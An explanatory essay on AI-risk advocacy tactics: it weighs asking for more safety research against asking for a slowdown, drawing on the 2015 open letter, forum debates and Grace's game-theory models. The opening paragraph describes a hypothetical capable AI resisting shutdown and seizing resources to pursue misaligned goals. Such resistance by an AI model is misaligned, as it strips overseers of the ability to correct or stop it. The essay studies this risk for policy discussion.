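# Asking for more AI safety research or for slower AI development: the choice of message in outreach on existential risk

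## The two messages and the people they are meant to reach

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Some researchers believe advanced artificial intelligence poses such a risk because several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody knows how to make sure that such a system has goals people would want it to pursue. Whatever its goals, a system is more likely to reach them if nobody switches it off and it controls plenty of resources. A very capable system with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to resist its makers, and it might succeed. Katja Grace, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), reported that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent.

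People who find the argument convincing have to decide what to ask of those they talk to. They can say that there is a serious unsolved safety problem and more people should work on it (the research message), or that building more capable AI at this pace is reckless and the companies doing it should slow down, pause or stop (the slowdown message). Hardly anyone resents a request for more safety research, but giving the slowdown message means telling anyone in the audience who works on building more capable AI that their job endangers everyone alive.

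### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research is meant to make AI systems do what people intend and to keep them from causing catastrophe. Its best-known part is alignment research, work on giving systems the goals their makers intended.

The distinction is clear in principle but less clear in practice, because some safety research also improves the product. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) borrow an example from a standard textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can keep emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. An engineer who fixes this has done a small piece of safety research and made a better vacuum cleaner. The commercial value of other safety research is harder to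 see. One example from the same paper is work on "corrigible" systems, which do not try to stop people from shutting them down or altering them.

The people overlap too. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that AI safety works as if oil companies and environmental campaigners formed a single "fossil fuel community" whose members all went to the same parties. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, both frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models). Their founders started both companies partly because they worried about safety, and a group of OpenAI safety researchers later left to found a third, Anthropic. An advocate who calls capabilities research reckless may therefore be criticizing a former colleague or the company that pays for the safety team.

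### The range of requests

The two messages are the ends of a range, and most real requests fall somewhere along it.

| Request | Who could grant it | What it implies about capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Fund safety research | Donors, companies, governments | Nothing; it can carry on as before |
| Move researchers into safety | Researchers and their employers | Some of its talent would do more good elsewhere |
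| Adopt safety standards | Companies, standards bodies, lawmakers | It needs checks that it now lacks |
| Slow down if danger signs appear | Frontier developers, lawmakers | It may become too dangerous to continue |
| Pause the largest training runs | Frontier developers, governments | It is too dangerous now |
| Prohibit superintelligence | Governments, probably several together | Its ultimate aim is unacceptable for the time being |

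A conditional commitment is a promise to slow or stop if a stated danger sign appears or a stated safeguard is missing. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risks, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people in most kinds of work. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and strong public support for their doing so. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including religious leaders, politicians of left and right, and five Nobel laureates. Judging by the signatures, at least, the far end of the range is not a fringe position.

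Someone who trains large models can sincerely support more funding, better standards and even a promise to stop at some future danger sign without changing their own work. They can't support a pause on the largest training runs in the same way, because that request makes sense only if the work they are doing is already too dangerous to continue at its present pace. Other listeners will feel accused by different requests. A pause on the largest runs would not affect the work of an academic who trains small models to read X-rays, while the head of a start-up may see a demand for compulsory standards as an attack on the business.

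The requests also overlap. Grace counts any shift of effort from riskier AI work to other work as "slowing down dangerous AI". By that definition, an advocate who persuades a capabilities researcher to switch to alignment has slowed AI a little, even if the advocate never mentions slowing down. In such a case, the research message and the slowdown message differ in the reason the advocate gives for switching, which is either that the researcher is needed in safety work or that the researcher's current work is harmful.

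### The 2015 open letter

The standard example of the research message is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute released in January 2015. The institute had first brought together AI builders from universities and industry and experts in economics, law and ethics for a long weekend in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes the meeting's aim as finding promising research directions. The organizers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission.

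The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is four paragraphs long. It opens with the field's successes, such as speech recognition and machine translation, then expresses the hope that AI might help end disease and poverty. Its one recommendation is "expanded research" aimed at making increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial". The word "extinction" does not appear, and the most negative word is "pitfalls". The letter contains no complaint about anyone's work. The signatories describe attention to the benefits of AI as an expansion of their field, which makes the letter agreeable for members of that field to sign.

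A longer document on research priorities, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, accompanied the letter. Its first part covers labor markets, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and methods for proving that software behaves as specified. AI that surpasses human performance in most cognitive tasks comes up only in the second part. The last topic before the conclusion is the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which a system rapidly and repeatedly improves itself. The document introduces this topic by quoting an earlier panel of AI researchers who were mostly skeptical of the idea but still thought more research worthwhile.

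Russell and colleagues justify the long-term research by analogy with home insurance. A homeowner does not need to think a fire likely to buy a policy; a non-negligible chance is enough. The analogy works because the premium is small, and they accordingly speak of a "modest investment". A pause would require a far larger sacrifice, so its advocates have to argue either that a catastrophe is fairly likely or that it would be so bad that even a small chance of it justifies a pause. Both arguments require saying things that the 2015 letter left out.

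By 11 January 2015, over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the field's own AI Magazine printed the letter in its winter issue. They included all three founders of DeepMind; Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory; and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, all prominent in the kind of machine learning that frontier developers now use. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization devoted to the danger of superintelligence, also signed it.

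In May 2015, Alexander compared public statements by researchers whom journalists had cast as skeptics with statements by those who worried about superintelligence. His post, Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, found that both camps recommended the same thing: a few bright people should start on the problem, and nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. LeCun, perhaps the best-known skeptic, thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant, but he still favored precautionary measures and guidelines. Alexander added that anyone demanding bans on AI research was an idiot, and that the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed. Future of Life Institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* reproduced the passage on the institute's website, though the institute was calling for a pause eight years later.

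Some signatories also wanted to make AI researchers look responsible, Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, told Popular Science for *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In the same article, Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, said that he and his colleagues wanted to show the press that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". He thought superintelligence was a suitable project for a few people. Because people like Selman signed, the list is better evidence of how many people an advocate can bring together by asking for research without mentioning extinction than of how many researchers feared extinction.

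The request brought in money almost at once. Elon Musk announced $10 million on 15 January for research grants to carry out the letter's recommendation, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Although the letter was mildly worded, its signatories still faced hostile readings. Popular Science complained that news outlets were presenting it as a call to rein in AI research, and by December two of the letter's organizers, Russell and Tegmark, were defending themselves in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites* (2015).

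### What each audience can do

AI researchers can act on the research message directly, by changing what they work on. They can also slow AI development, by refusing certain jobs or agreeing on limits. Grace mentions the biologists who organized a moratorium on early recombinant DNA experiments and then drew up guidelines that prohibited some of the experiments. But a single researcher who refuses to train a large model mostly leaves the job for someone else to fill.

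Company leaders can pay for safety teams and give them access to the newest models, and they can delay their own training runs. Grace guessed that persuading the ten most relevant laboratory heads would produce a decent slowdown, but admitted to having little evidence for this. A company that slows down alone may fall behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticized the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter as short on technical detail, yet two months after its release he signed a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) reported. That sentence is far more alarming than anything in the 2015 letter, but it asks nobody to stop doing anything. This suggests that company leaders can find a request to slow down harder to accept than a warning about extinction.

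Members of the public cannot do alignment research, so the research message gives them little to do beyond approving of the spending. The slowdown message asks for things they do have, namely votes and disapproval. Grace argues that broad condemnation of risky AI work would find its way into job choices, company policies and national laws, and that the people condemning it would not need to understand the technology, since obstructing something takes much less knowledge than making it run well. (A reader who cares about what gets obstructed may find that less reassuring than she does.)

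Lawmakers can fund research, and they can compel every company in their country at once, including those whose leaders can't be shamed into acting. They could require safety standards or restrict the supply of computing power. They can't compel companies abroad, however, and Astral Codex Ten names China as the biggest problem for any American plan to slow AI through regulation.

An advocate's choice of audience therefore partly determines the choice of message. Safety research needs the cooperation of people who can do it, whereas a government could impose a slowdown on researchers who strongly oppose it. But each audience can also hear what advocates tell the other. A researcher may read in the newspaper what a campaigner told a legislature, and in 2015 AI researchers saw the press report a text they had written to calm the public as an alarm.

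### Good policy and good tactics

People who argue about the slowdown message often confuse whether a slowdown would be good with whether asking for one is a good way to reduce the risk. Alexander's essay makes an argument about each. He worries that a campaign of shame would slow only the companies that respond to shaming, and that less careful companies, or China, would then reach superintelligence first. That is a reason to doubt that a partial slowdown would make anyone safer, regardless of how campaigners asked for it. He also worries that hostility toward AI companies would cause safety researchers to lose their funding, their access to models and the goodwill of the wider field. This would be a reason not to ask for a slowdown even if a slower pace were better for the world.

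Grace quotes a tactical objection from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. He expected an attempt to slow research through regulation to fail, because almost everyone likes scientific progress, and to leave AI researchers thinking of safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". His objection does not imply that a slowdown itself would be bad.

A request can do some good even if no one grants it. No company paused in response to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause. In MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the “pause” letter* (2023), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the letter's key goal had been to make the conversation mainstream, so that researchers and executives who were privately anxious would feel safe saying so. Someone who thinks a six-month pause is pointless as policy can still judge the letter by whether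 it achieved that goal.

The choice of message depends mainly on the tactical question, but the policy question still matters because there is no use in asking skillfully for something harmful.

Advocates who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about tactics, largely because they disagree about how audiences will react. They dispute whether AI researchers take the slowdown message as an attack and stop listening to people who work on safety, and whether the public and lawmakers are more receptive to it than researchers are. They also dispute follow-through, the step from accepting that the problem is serious to supporting a slowdown without being asked to. If most people take that step, the research message can build support for both research and a slowdown with less risk of backlash; if few do, somebody has to ask for a slowdown directly. Advocates also disagree about the radical flank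 effect, which is the change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its more radical members. Blunt advocates might make moderate ones look reasonable, or might discredit them by association. Some doubt that messages matter this much, and think that what AI systems did between 2023 and 2026 persuaded more people than any advocate did.

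## The case for asking for more safety research

Advocates who prefer asking for more safety research usually have in mind the researchers who build AI. Those researchers could move into safety work or turn down the most dangerous capabilities work, but advocates cannot force them to do either, so much depends on whether they keep listening. Several of the main statements of this view date from 2022, when alarm was growing on safety researchers' online forums and people there kept asking why nobody was trying to stop the AI companies.

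### How an accusation spoils later conversations

One forum post that year proposed persuading the leading researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) to stop. Byrnes replied with an imagined conversation in which an advocate curses a capabilities researcher for hastening the apocalypse and invites them to join in opposing knowledge and progress. The researcher curses back and tells the advocate to go away.

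Byrnes worried less about the advocate's wasted afternoon than about the effect on later conversations. The researcher now believes that they have heard the case for AI risk, when what they heard was an insult and a poor argument. When somebody else later presents a careful version, the researcher remembers the subject as stupid and doesn't listen. The harm therefore falls mostly on later advocates, not the first one.

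Byrnes therefore wanted advocates to treat capabilities researchers as future allies. He recommended good teaching, friendly argument when the subject comes up, and more research to build a rigorous argument that catastrophe is likely, if it is. He pointed out that some reasonable people have worked through all the arguments and still put the chance of doom below 10 percent. An advocate who assumes that anyone still building AI must be ignorant or wicked will misjudge them, and they will notice.

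Byrnes made an exception for listeners who already accept the danger. The post's author had talked to people at EleutherAI, a group that builds openly available language models, and the conversation had gone reasonably well. Byrnes guessed that this was because they were already convinced. Someone who believes that AGI may kill everyone can take the claim that their own project brings that closer as information about the project. A skeptic who hears the same claim has to accept the danger and their own guilt at once. The exception is much more useful in private conversation, where an advocate can find out what the listener believes before deciding how blunt to be, than in a newspaper article that both kinds of researcher will read.

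Byrnes also worried about who would join, because he thought almost none of the people he wanted working on AI risk were the kind drawn to movements that sabotage their enemies. If he is right, a hostile campaign would change the safety community's membership as well as its reputation, and the new members would presumably make the next campaign more hostile.

He objects to asking AGI researchers to stop, but he doesn't oppose slowing down. He wrote that with a magic wand he might wish for the top AGI researchers to stop, at least until safety research had made more progress. The remark about regulation that Grace quotes is consistent with this.

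Byrnes does a lot of gentle outreach himself, so his guess about how researchers react deserves some weight. But he made up the conversation, and he gave the advocate an opening line that no sensible campaigner would use. A campaigner might politely say that companies should pause their largest training runs until someone knows how to control the results. Byrnes's comment shows why the rude version would fail. It is harder to tell whether the polite version would also make researchers stop listening, and an imagined conversation isn't enough evidence to decide.

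In *Reshaping the AI Industry* (2022), Thane Ruthenis was more willing than Byrnes to consider outside pressure on the industry, but agreed that failed attempts at persuasion often make later ones much harder. He explained why by summarizing a paper on changing public opinion, and repeated the summary in a follow-up, *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025). According to that summary, persuasion works badly on people who know a subject well and works best the first time anyone tries it. A failed attempt leaves the listener better informed and still unconvinced, which makes them harder for the next advocate to persuade.

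By 2025, however, Ruthenis thought that nearly all the machine-learning researchers who cared about the question had made up their minds, and that more papers and demonstrations would not move them. He concluded that advocates should turn to the general public, most of whom had not yet formed a view. If he is right, the case for gentleness is weaker, because little of the goodwill that Byrnes wanted to protect can still be turned into agreement. A commenter disagreed, saying that machine-learning researchers revise their views on these questions all the time. Ruthenis still cared about first impressions, but his concern was now with the public. He worried that early street protests would introduce people to existential risk through what they took to be a crazy fringe.

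### A claim that skeptics can accept

Ruthenis wrote in 2022 that advocates would have a hard time persuading researchers and managers in the AI industry, who had already heard about AI risk and had not been convinced. Koen Holtman, commenting under the post, thought that how hard it would be depended on what advocates were trying to prove. They would struggle to convince most of the industry that an AI apocalypse is close to inevitable, as Yudkowsky had come to believe, but they could instead say that "more work is needed on reducing long-term AI risks". Holtman recommended this message even to advocates who think Yudkowsky is entirely correct, because researchers might agree with it while disagreeing with Yudkowsky about everything else.

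The claim that AI needs more safety research is easy to accept because many different beliefs support it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90 percent will agree, and so will someone who puts it at 1 percent and sees the research as insurance. A researcher who finds talk of extinction silly may still agree, because today's models do things their makers didn't intend. Far fewer beliefs support a demand to stop the largest training runs.

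For the same reason, an advocate learns very little from a researcher's agreement. LeCun could sign the 2015 letter while thinking an AI uprising very unlikely. Holtman acknowledged the difficulty and added that most of the researchers who agreed would not change careers. He said advocates should treat this as a separate problem, because trying to solve both at once by making people deeply afraid was a losing strategy. That may be good advice about what to do first. But he did not say how to solve the second problem, and until somebody does, his approach could produce an industry full of people who sincerely think safety needs more work but do not change what they do.

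Ruthenis gave an example of why this would matter. Suppose someone finds a reliable way to align AI systems, but it raises the computing power needed to train any model by 10 percent, or is a bit awkward to use. Researchers who merely agree that safety is important might ignore it. Companies might promise to adopt it as soon as their models become dangerous, then misjudge when that is. He wanted researchers who would put up with some inconvenience for the sake of safety, and he asked how advocates could convince them later if they couldn't do it now. By his standard, advocates should give more weight to how many researchers have accepted some inconvenience, however small, than to how many say they agree.

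Holtman's advice also raises a question of candor. An advocate who believes that extinction is nearly certain but says only that more work is needed is telling the truth but leaving out what the listener would most want to know. Ruthenis suggests testing any clever plan by asking whether it would fail, and cost its authors their credibility, if everyone learned of it and the reasoning behind it. Byrnes passes easily, since he said in public both that he might wish for a stop and that he didn't think people should demand one. An advocate who praises a researcher's interest in safety while privately hoping the researcher will come to see their own job as indefensible has more to fear from being found out.

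### Shame and the careful companies

The question Alexander heard most often when he wrote about AI safety was why people who fear AI aren't hostile to AI companies, as environmental campaigners are to oil companies. On Astral Codex Ten, he illustrates the difference by imagining a "fossil fuel community" that works like the AI one. Exxon and Shell would do "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would do "fossil fuel safety", and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. This arrangement would be absurd in the oil business.

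He had in mind mild, legal hostility. People might glare a little at a friend who takes a capabilities job, instead of admiring the friend's exciting project as they do now. They might also agitate for regulation, which can be effective even when clumsy. He thought European rules on genetically modified organisms and American restrictions on nuclear power had more or less stopped those industries.

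Alexander nevertheless favored keeping the peace, mainly because he thought shaming would work only on companies that cared about safety. In 2022 he thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where concern about safety was part of the culture and staff mixed with safety advocates. If their leaders had a change of heart, or enough employees complained and quit, those companies would slow down and the technological lead would pass to the companies just behind them. He named Facebook and Salesforce, which he thought cared less. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible.

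Alexander asked whether people would rather OpenAI reached superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook reached it in 2044. In the second case, the campaign for slower development has gained four more years for alignment research. But Alexander expected OpenAI to try whatever half-finished safety measures researchers had by then, even if they added time and expense, and he doubted that Facebook would. He also thought a clear lead was valuable, because a company that is well ahead can study safety at its own pace, while companies in a close race have time only for the measures their products need to work at all.

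AI differs most from oil in how much it may matter who produces it. A barrel of oil warms the planet by about the same amount whoever sells it, so if a campaigner shames a careful oil company out of drilling and a careless rival drills instead, the campaigner has at worst achieved nothing. But if the danger from superintelligence depends heavily on who builds it, shaming a careful AI company into slowing down could leave the world worse off.

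The choice then depends on how much time the campaign gains and how much care it loses, and nobody has measured either. Alexander admitted that he had invented the dates. He wrote that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might bring so much progress in alignment that even skeptical companies would take notice.

Alexander's argument also requires the careful companies to stay careful, and the history he tells is not encouraging. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis about superintelligence, and Alexander speculated that the company had hoped to gather the talent in one place so that nobody would need to race. Then OpenAI, whose founders also talked about safety, probably started a race with DeepMind. Meanwhile, Google had been taking away DeepMind's autonomy. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to be more careful still, but Alexander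 reported that well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had already gone wrong, and he thought it was "probably only a matter of time". He was writing in 2022, so a company that reached superintelligence in 2040 would have to keep its good intentions for eighteen years. If it loses them to competition within five, shielding it from criticism will protect the lead of a company that is no safer than its competitors.

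The argument also does not apply to a slowdown that binds every company. Alexander considered several ways for the American government to impose one. Safety advocates might form a coalition with critics of biased algorithms, conservatives hostile to technology, labor unions and civil libertarians. They might instead make a deal with the leading companies that allowed only three of them to research AGI, and only slowly. Alexander hated this idea but would accept it if necessary. Governments could also restrict the use of personal data for training, which would slow research without attacking the companies directly.

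Since none of these rules would apply in China, he extended the choice to include China reaching superintelligence in 2048. An agreement with China sounded very hard to him, but when he said so to people who work on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point. The concession matters because asking for research alone brings safety only if researchers solve the technical problem in time. If that is the harder task, difficulty is a poor reason for refusing to ask for an agreement.

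*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a short forum post, gives other reasons to worry about campaigns for regulation. Governments can easily adopt AI rules for reasons unrelated to existential risk, and those rules may make it harder to pass better ones later. Governments that hear a technology is dangerous may also decide to invest in it before their rivals do. Both objections are strongest against campaigns that ask for a pause or slowdown without explaining existential risk. They also apply somewhat to requests for research, even ones as mild as the 2015 letter, though it is easier to recover from funding the wrong research than from passing a badly aimed law.

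### What companies give, and what they get

Alexander described relations between the safety community and the frontier developers as a sort of alliance. He thought the companies' safety teams did good work, and that the companies funded them well and let them use the latest models. That access matters because outsiders can't experiment on unreleased models, which are likely to show new dangers first. He thought safety advocates might lose all of this if they "declared war" on the companies.

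The alliance might itself slow AI development somewhat. One team was trying to get the companies to agree on a common policy about publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening. Friendly companies could also help draft regulations. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and led DeepMind, sometimes said that he might slow down as superintelligence approached, and Alexander hoped that other companies could be persuaded to join him. A researcher whom Hassabis trusts is better placed than a protester to hold him to that. Alexander found the argument for turning on the companies fairly weak and described doing so as a betrayal of allies, a description that Grace rejects.

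Alexander lists what safety researchers get from the companies but says much less about what the companies get in return, although his essay contains a good example. When Anthropic raised $580 million, a headline described the money as being for AI safety and research, and according to Alexander most of it came from people convinced by the company's safety-conscious pitch. A reputation for safety thus helped to fund a company that builds frontier models.

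Respectability can also help a company hire, since a talented graduate with doubts about AGI may be more willing to take a capabilities job at a company that employs well-known safety researchers. If those researchers need access to the company's models for their work, they have a reason to say little about its pace, and that reason gets stronger as the access becomes more valuable. An outsider then can't tell whether they are silent because they are content or afraid of losing access.

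It is also unclear how much the companies would withdraw in response to outside campaigners. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented under Ruthenis's post that machine-learning researchers greatly underrated techniques for improving human supervision of AI systems, even if those techniques were judged only by their near-term usefulness and intellectual interest. A company that needs such techniques to make a product work as intended would be foolish to abandon them because of public criticism. Research with no obvious commercial value, such as work on systems that accept being switched off, depends more on the company's goodwill and would be easier to cut, so the access argument is strongest for that kind of work.

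### What recruits add

The most concrete result an advocate can get from the research message is a researcher moving into safety. Each one adds to a small field, and anyone who comes from capabilities research also reduces the number of people doing that work.

Recruiting AI researchers into safety increases safety research proportionally much more than it reduces other AI research. Ruthenis gives the ratio of safety research to other AI research as 1 to 49, which would mean 20 safety researchers in a field of 1,000. If ten of the others switched, safety research would grow by half and the rest of the field would shrink by about 1 percent. Some researchers matter much more than others, so losing ten important ones could hurt a company more than this suggests. Still, recruitment is mainly a way to get more safety research done, and a weak way to slow capabilities research.

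Most potential recruits don't work at frontier developers. Alexander described them as undergraduates, graduate students, academics and contributors to open-source projects who were neutral or somewhat favorable toward safety. He feared that an all-out campaign against AI research would make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a hostile faction trying to destroy their way of life. Advocates might still convert a few, but with more difficulty. These people would lose nothing if the largest training runs were paused, but they generally like AI research, and he expected them to take an attack on it personally.

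A friendly message doesn't give a recruit a job, however. An anonymous commenter under *Reshaping the AI Industry* wrote that graduate students do most academic research and need results to put on a CV. A student who hasn't contributed to a paper at a top conference by the second or third year may face an awkward talk about their future. The ideal topic produces a finished paper in less than a year and leads to several more, and the commenter didn't think AI safety offered anything like that in 2022. Schulman also gave practical reasons for the neglect of alignment techniques: the field had marketed them badly, it lacked benchmarks and datasets, and experiments required human subjects and a lot of computing power. Neither mentioned hostility between safety advocates and researchers. If they are right, money and better-defined problems would bring in more recruits than a change of tone.

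Logan Riggs suggested paying some of the top machine-learning researchers a large sum to work on alignment for three months, with an enormous prize if they solved it. He expected them to fail. As Ruthenis describes it, the hope was that failing would teach them how hard the problem is and that their opinion would spread through the field. Ruthenis liked the idea but worried that participants might solve an easier problem and then insist that it was the real one.

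Even so, he did not believe that recruitment could be enough. Even if many researchers switched to alignment, a multibillion-dollar industry would still have the same incentives, and companies could replace the engineers they lost. He wanted to change what the industry rewards, and one method he mentioned was social pressure on the leading companies, which he thought would make safety-related research more appealing. But Alexander expected pressure to drive recruits away. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether young researchers see the pressure as aimed at a few companies or at the whole field.

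Alexander's worry about careful companies also applies to individuals. The capabilities researchers most likely to switch to safety research are those who were already uneasy, and when they leave, the remaining team is on average less worried about what it is building. Moving to a safety team in the same company avoids part of this loss but brings the dependence on access described above.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who commented under the same post, doubted that safety research can be cleanly separated from capabilities research. He expected any group able to solve the hard parts of alignment to be far ahead of the mainstream on capabilities too, because understanding how to align a general intelligence involves understanding how to build one efficiently. If he is right, a capabilities researcher recruited into safety work may continue to advance capabilities.

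Wentworth also gave a reason for wanting the recruits anyway. Ruthenis had written that getting the AI industry to take the risk seriously was both necessary and sufficient for survival. Wentworth replied that it would only delay the danger. Computing power would keep getting cheaper and published methods would keep accumulating, though more slowly, until a hacker could build an unsafe AI in a basement. Even if every company stopped tomorrow, somebody would still have to solve the technical problem before that happened.

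## The case for arguing openly that AI development should slow down

Byrnes was answering a 2022 forum post by a pseudonymous writer called lc, who proposed persuading leading AGI researchers to stop. The post opens with the example of Israel, which has built missile defenses in case Iran gets a nuclear bomb but also works to delay that by getting its allies to impose sanctions, sabotaging facilities and trying to persuade nuclear scientists to defect. Telling an Israeli strategist that Iran will get the bomb eventually would not end these efforts, lc argued, because every day without an Iranian bomb is worth having.

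Many of lc's readers thought AGI was a much greater danger than an Iranian nuclear bomb, and some thought alignment research had little hope of succeeding. Their pessimism didn't lead them to favor delay, which puzzled lc. An advocate who expects alignment research to fail gains very little by asking for more of it, and the more pessimistic they are, the more reason they have to try to slow AI development. Yet lc found the subject close to taboo among people who had devoted their lives to preventing an AI catastrophe.

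Grace suspects that talk of slowing AI makes people think of sabotage or terrorism, when it could mean something as dull as lobbying companies to agree on when to hold back a model. lc proposed conversation and nonviolent resistance, but one reader still felt the need to ask people not to harm AI researchers, perhaps partly because lc had started with Iran.

The post also describes lc's attempt to talk with members of EleutherAI, who largely agreed that AGI was dangerous but kept releasing language models and publishing research that made such models better. In the group's online chat room, lc told them that this was speeding up everyone's death, then argued politely with several of them for about an hour. Some admitted that publishing a particular technical post had been a mistake, and that they had a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing cool things no matter how dangerous they were.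 Soon afterward the group tried using its models for alignment research, but it had already mentioned such plans, and lc did not claim to know whether the conversation had made a difference.

lc wanted an organization that would do this properly. It could talk to the same people more than once, test which approaches worked, and help anyone who wanted to leave find another career. Its staff also wouldn't have to worry about giving anyone dangerous ideas, since the researchers they talked to would already be building AGI.

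A commenter warned that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not share EleutherAI's beliefs, and that lc's opening line would go badly at DeepMind. Another raised the common concern that only the most careful researchers would leave. lc replied that a careful researcher who speeds up AGI does little to restrain anyone. lc thought the conversations were worthwhile even if few people resigned, because researchers who accepted the argument but kept their jobs out of inertia could still push their companies toward alignment work and better safeguards.

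### Waiting for a better moment

One commenter under lc's post had argued against such campaigns for years before changing their mind. They used to think advocates should avoid antagonizing the AI industry, which meant "don't call for bans, at least not yet". They based this on a comparison with climate change. Governments find it very hard to limit fossil fuels even though climatologists agree almost unanimously about the long-term harm. The commenter argued that it would be much harder if climatology didn't exist and the only acknowledged experts on the effects of burning oil were petroleum engineers and oil executives. AI was in that position, because the acknowledged experts on AI were the people building it. If advocates could convince those people, they would be better placed than climate campaigners have ever been.

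The commenter changed their mind for two reasons. Their median estimate for the arrival of AGI had moved from about 2040 to about 2030, which left much less time to win over the industry. They also no longer relied on the assumption that a ban or slowdown would get easier to achieve as AGI approached and alarming demonstrations and accidents alerted people to the danger.

Neither consideration refutes the climate comparison. If an advocate calls for a ban while most recognized experts build AI for a living, governments will still ask those experts for advice. But "not yet" is good advice only if there is time to wait and waiting makes the request easier to grant. The commenter had come to doubt both. They still wanted a well-coordinated group to make the request, after a lot of planning, because they feared what individuals might do on their own.

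Some advocates hope that an accident, which they call a warning shot, will alert people to the danger of AI. In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, argues that such an event persuades people only if they already know what it would mean and quickly recognize it as confirmation that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action. Elmore had this reaction when she first saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, but someone who had never heard the argument that AI is dangerous could see only an impressive product.

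*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes a similar point. It compares AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury is the cause. The alchemists can see that something is wrong, but not what they should stop doing. If this is right, an advocate who waits for an accident before arguing for a slowdown will find that the public has drawn no conclusion from it, or a different one.

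### Betrayal and punishment

Alexander had called turning on the AI companies a betrayal of allies. People in the safety community often called it "defection", the game theory term for breaking a cooperative arrangement to get one's own way. Grace thinks this is the wrong word. AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many of them agree that the risk is serious, so someone who pushes for caution is serving their interests too. She also denies that researchers have any moral right to endanger everyone else. And she doesn't see what was cooperative about the arrangement, in which safety advocates kept their real wishes to themselves while the companies built dangerous AI.

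She accepts that the companies might react badly, but would describe this fear as "we might get punished". If asking for a slowdown is a betrayal, a decent person shouldn't do it even when it would work, but if it only risks punishment, an advocate can ask how severe the punishment would be and whether the request is worth it. For example, a safety researcher who might lose access to unreleased models could weigh that access against speaking freely.

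Grace also thinks that talk of betrayal could itself do harm. If someone calls seeing their friends "cheating on my partner", the partner may reasonably start to feel hurt by something innocent. Similarly, researchers who hear safety advocates describe a request for caution as treachery may learn to see it that way.

Grace's argument is weakest for a researcher who has considered the risk carefully and found it tiny. She admits that the case would be more complicated if researchers were confident their work was safe and she merely disagreed, but she answers that nobody can responsibly be so confident when the median researcher in surveys is not. A researcher who found the risk tiny may not be convinced by this, and is unlikely to experience the request as cooperation. Using a different name for the danger of antagonizing researchers also does not reduce it. Byrnes predicted that researchers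 would come to see safety advocates as enemies, and this prediction could be correct even if their resentment would be unfair.

Grace's other objection is to the word "we". People ask whether "we" can afford to upset the AI companies, and usually mean the AI safety community. Most people on Earth don't belong to that community, have no alliance with the companies to betray, and have as much to lose as anyone. Even if safety researchers had to keep quiet for the sake of good relations, somebody else could ask for the slowdown. (Whether the companies would then blame the safety researchers anyway is harder to say.)

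People make the same mistake about countries. Americans often assume that their government can't slow AI down because China would continue. If the United States would agree to a mutual slowdown but is afraid to slow down alone, China is in an excellent position to propose one, and an advocate could try to tell people in China so. Grace had just written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia for a survey. About a hundred replied, and she found dealing with them much like dealing with researchers in the United States.

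### When racing makes sense

Alexander mainly worried that criticism would slow down the careful companies and give careless ones the lead. Grace replied that whether a company should race to build advanced AI depends on how dangerous that AI would be, and she illustrated this with simple game-theory models.

In an ordinary arms race, each of two players decides whether to build weapons at a cost of one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth ten units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then supposes that if either player builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both lose everything they have, again worth ten units each. The average results are as follows.

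| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 for each | −1 for you, −10 for the other |
| You hold back | −10 for you, −1 for the other | 0 for each |

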